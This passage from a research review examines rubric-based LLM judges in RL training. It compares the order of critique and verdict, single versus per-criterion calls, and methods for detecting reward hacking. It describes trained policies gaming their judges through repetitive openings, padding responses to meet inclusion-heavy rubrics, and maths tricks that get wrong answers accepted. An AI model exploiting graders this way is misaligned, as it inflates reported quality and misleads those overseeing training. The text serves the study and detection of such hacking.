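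A policy could also earn a high gold rating with repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. Having people, or at least both kinds of grader, evaluate both sets of policies would be a much better test of whether reasoning helps.

### Critiques before and after the verdict

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only what the judge writes, keeping the model and the rubric the same. Two untrained judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, and two small policies trained with GRPO on the results. With two tests per subject, this gives 16 comparisons. The table averages them on a scale from 0 to 100, and gpt-oss-120b graded the tests.

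| What the judge writes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict, one call per criterion | 34.6 |
| Verdict only, one call per criterion | 35.0 |
| Verdict, then critique, one call per criterion | 35.6 |
| Critique, then verdict, all criteria in one call | 33.9 |

Writing a critique before the verdict didn't help on average, so the judge could skip it and save most of its output tokens. With a larger 7-billion-parameter policy, the three orders with one call per criterion scored within about half a point of each other.

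The best order in the table, with the verdict before the critique, suggests a further saving. The critique can't affect a verdict that comes before it, so a user could keep the same prompt, stop the judge after the verdict, and get the same reward from only a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. The case for it is strongest with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where asking for the verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. The other judge is a reasoning model and may have reasoned before writing either the verdict or the critique.

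Putting all the criteria in one call also saves computation, but it made the smaller judge more lenient and its rewards less varied. On science questions, the share of prompts for which every rollout got the same reward rose from 3–5% to 25–34%, which gave GRPO less training signal. The drawback was small with gpt-oss-20b, so a single call may be reasonable with a stronger judge.

Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false takes almost no extra computation and gave better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Part of this gain may come from prompting the judge to give the numerical score before the explanation.

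These results may not hold in longer training runs. The paper's reward statistics cover only the first 80 steps, but the policies that Liu and colleagues trained needed 700 or more steps to learn their most effective trick. A short run can show which judge gives a useful signal early in training, but not which one a policy will eventually exploit.

### How far a model can serve as the gold standard

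Researchers often detect reward hacking by grading the policy with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did so every 20 steps, using a judge from a different model family. A constant bias would shift the stronger judge's scores but wouldn't make them fall as the training reward rises. The paper acknowledges that the test can't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change with the policy, as happened with gpt-oss-120b. A fall in the stronger judge's scores is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise is much weaker evidence of improvement.

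Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies on maths against fixed judges that weren't given the answers. The judges accepted more and more solutions while true accuracy stayed flat or fell. Tricks that worked on the two larger judges also partly worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family, but tricks that worked on the smallest judge hardly worked on it at all. This is possibly because better judges have fewer weaknesses that other models don't share, so the tricks that still work on them are more likely to work on other models too.

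The IFEval scores are the more trustworthy part of the GRPO comparison between RM-R1 and Rubric-ARM because a program checks the responses, so self-praise in a response can't raise its score.

The gold-standard model in the first study also makes ordinary mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used it as the training judge, and all three of that study's frontier models rejected 15 to 21% of the medical criteria that this judge newly credited as the policy trained.

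Whether the judges used the rubrics affected the results even more than which model was the judge. When the three frontier models compared responses using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so adding material was an easy way to score higher. The scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues also come from rubrics, and could hide a similar loss of quality.

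Someone training with a judge that uses little compute could also watch for the point where the policy stops improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a test for this that needs no outside judge. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The test then measures how much the probability the policy assigns to those responses drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it.

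In four training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the frontier models' rubric scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the judge's own scores were still near their highest at the end of training, long after the frontier models' scores had peaked. The measure could therefore help a user stop training near that peak and keep most of the benefit of a cheap judge. But it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.
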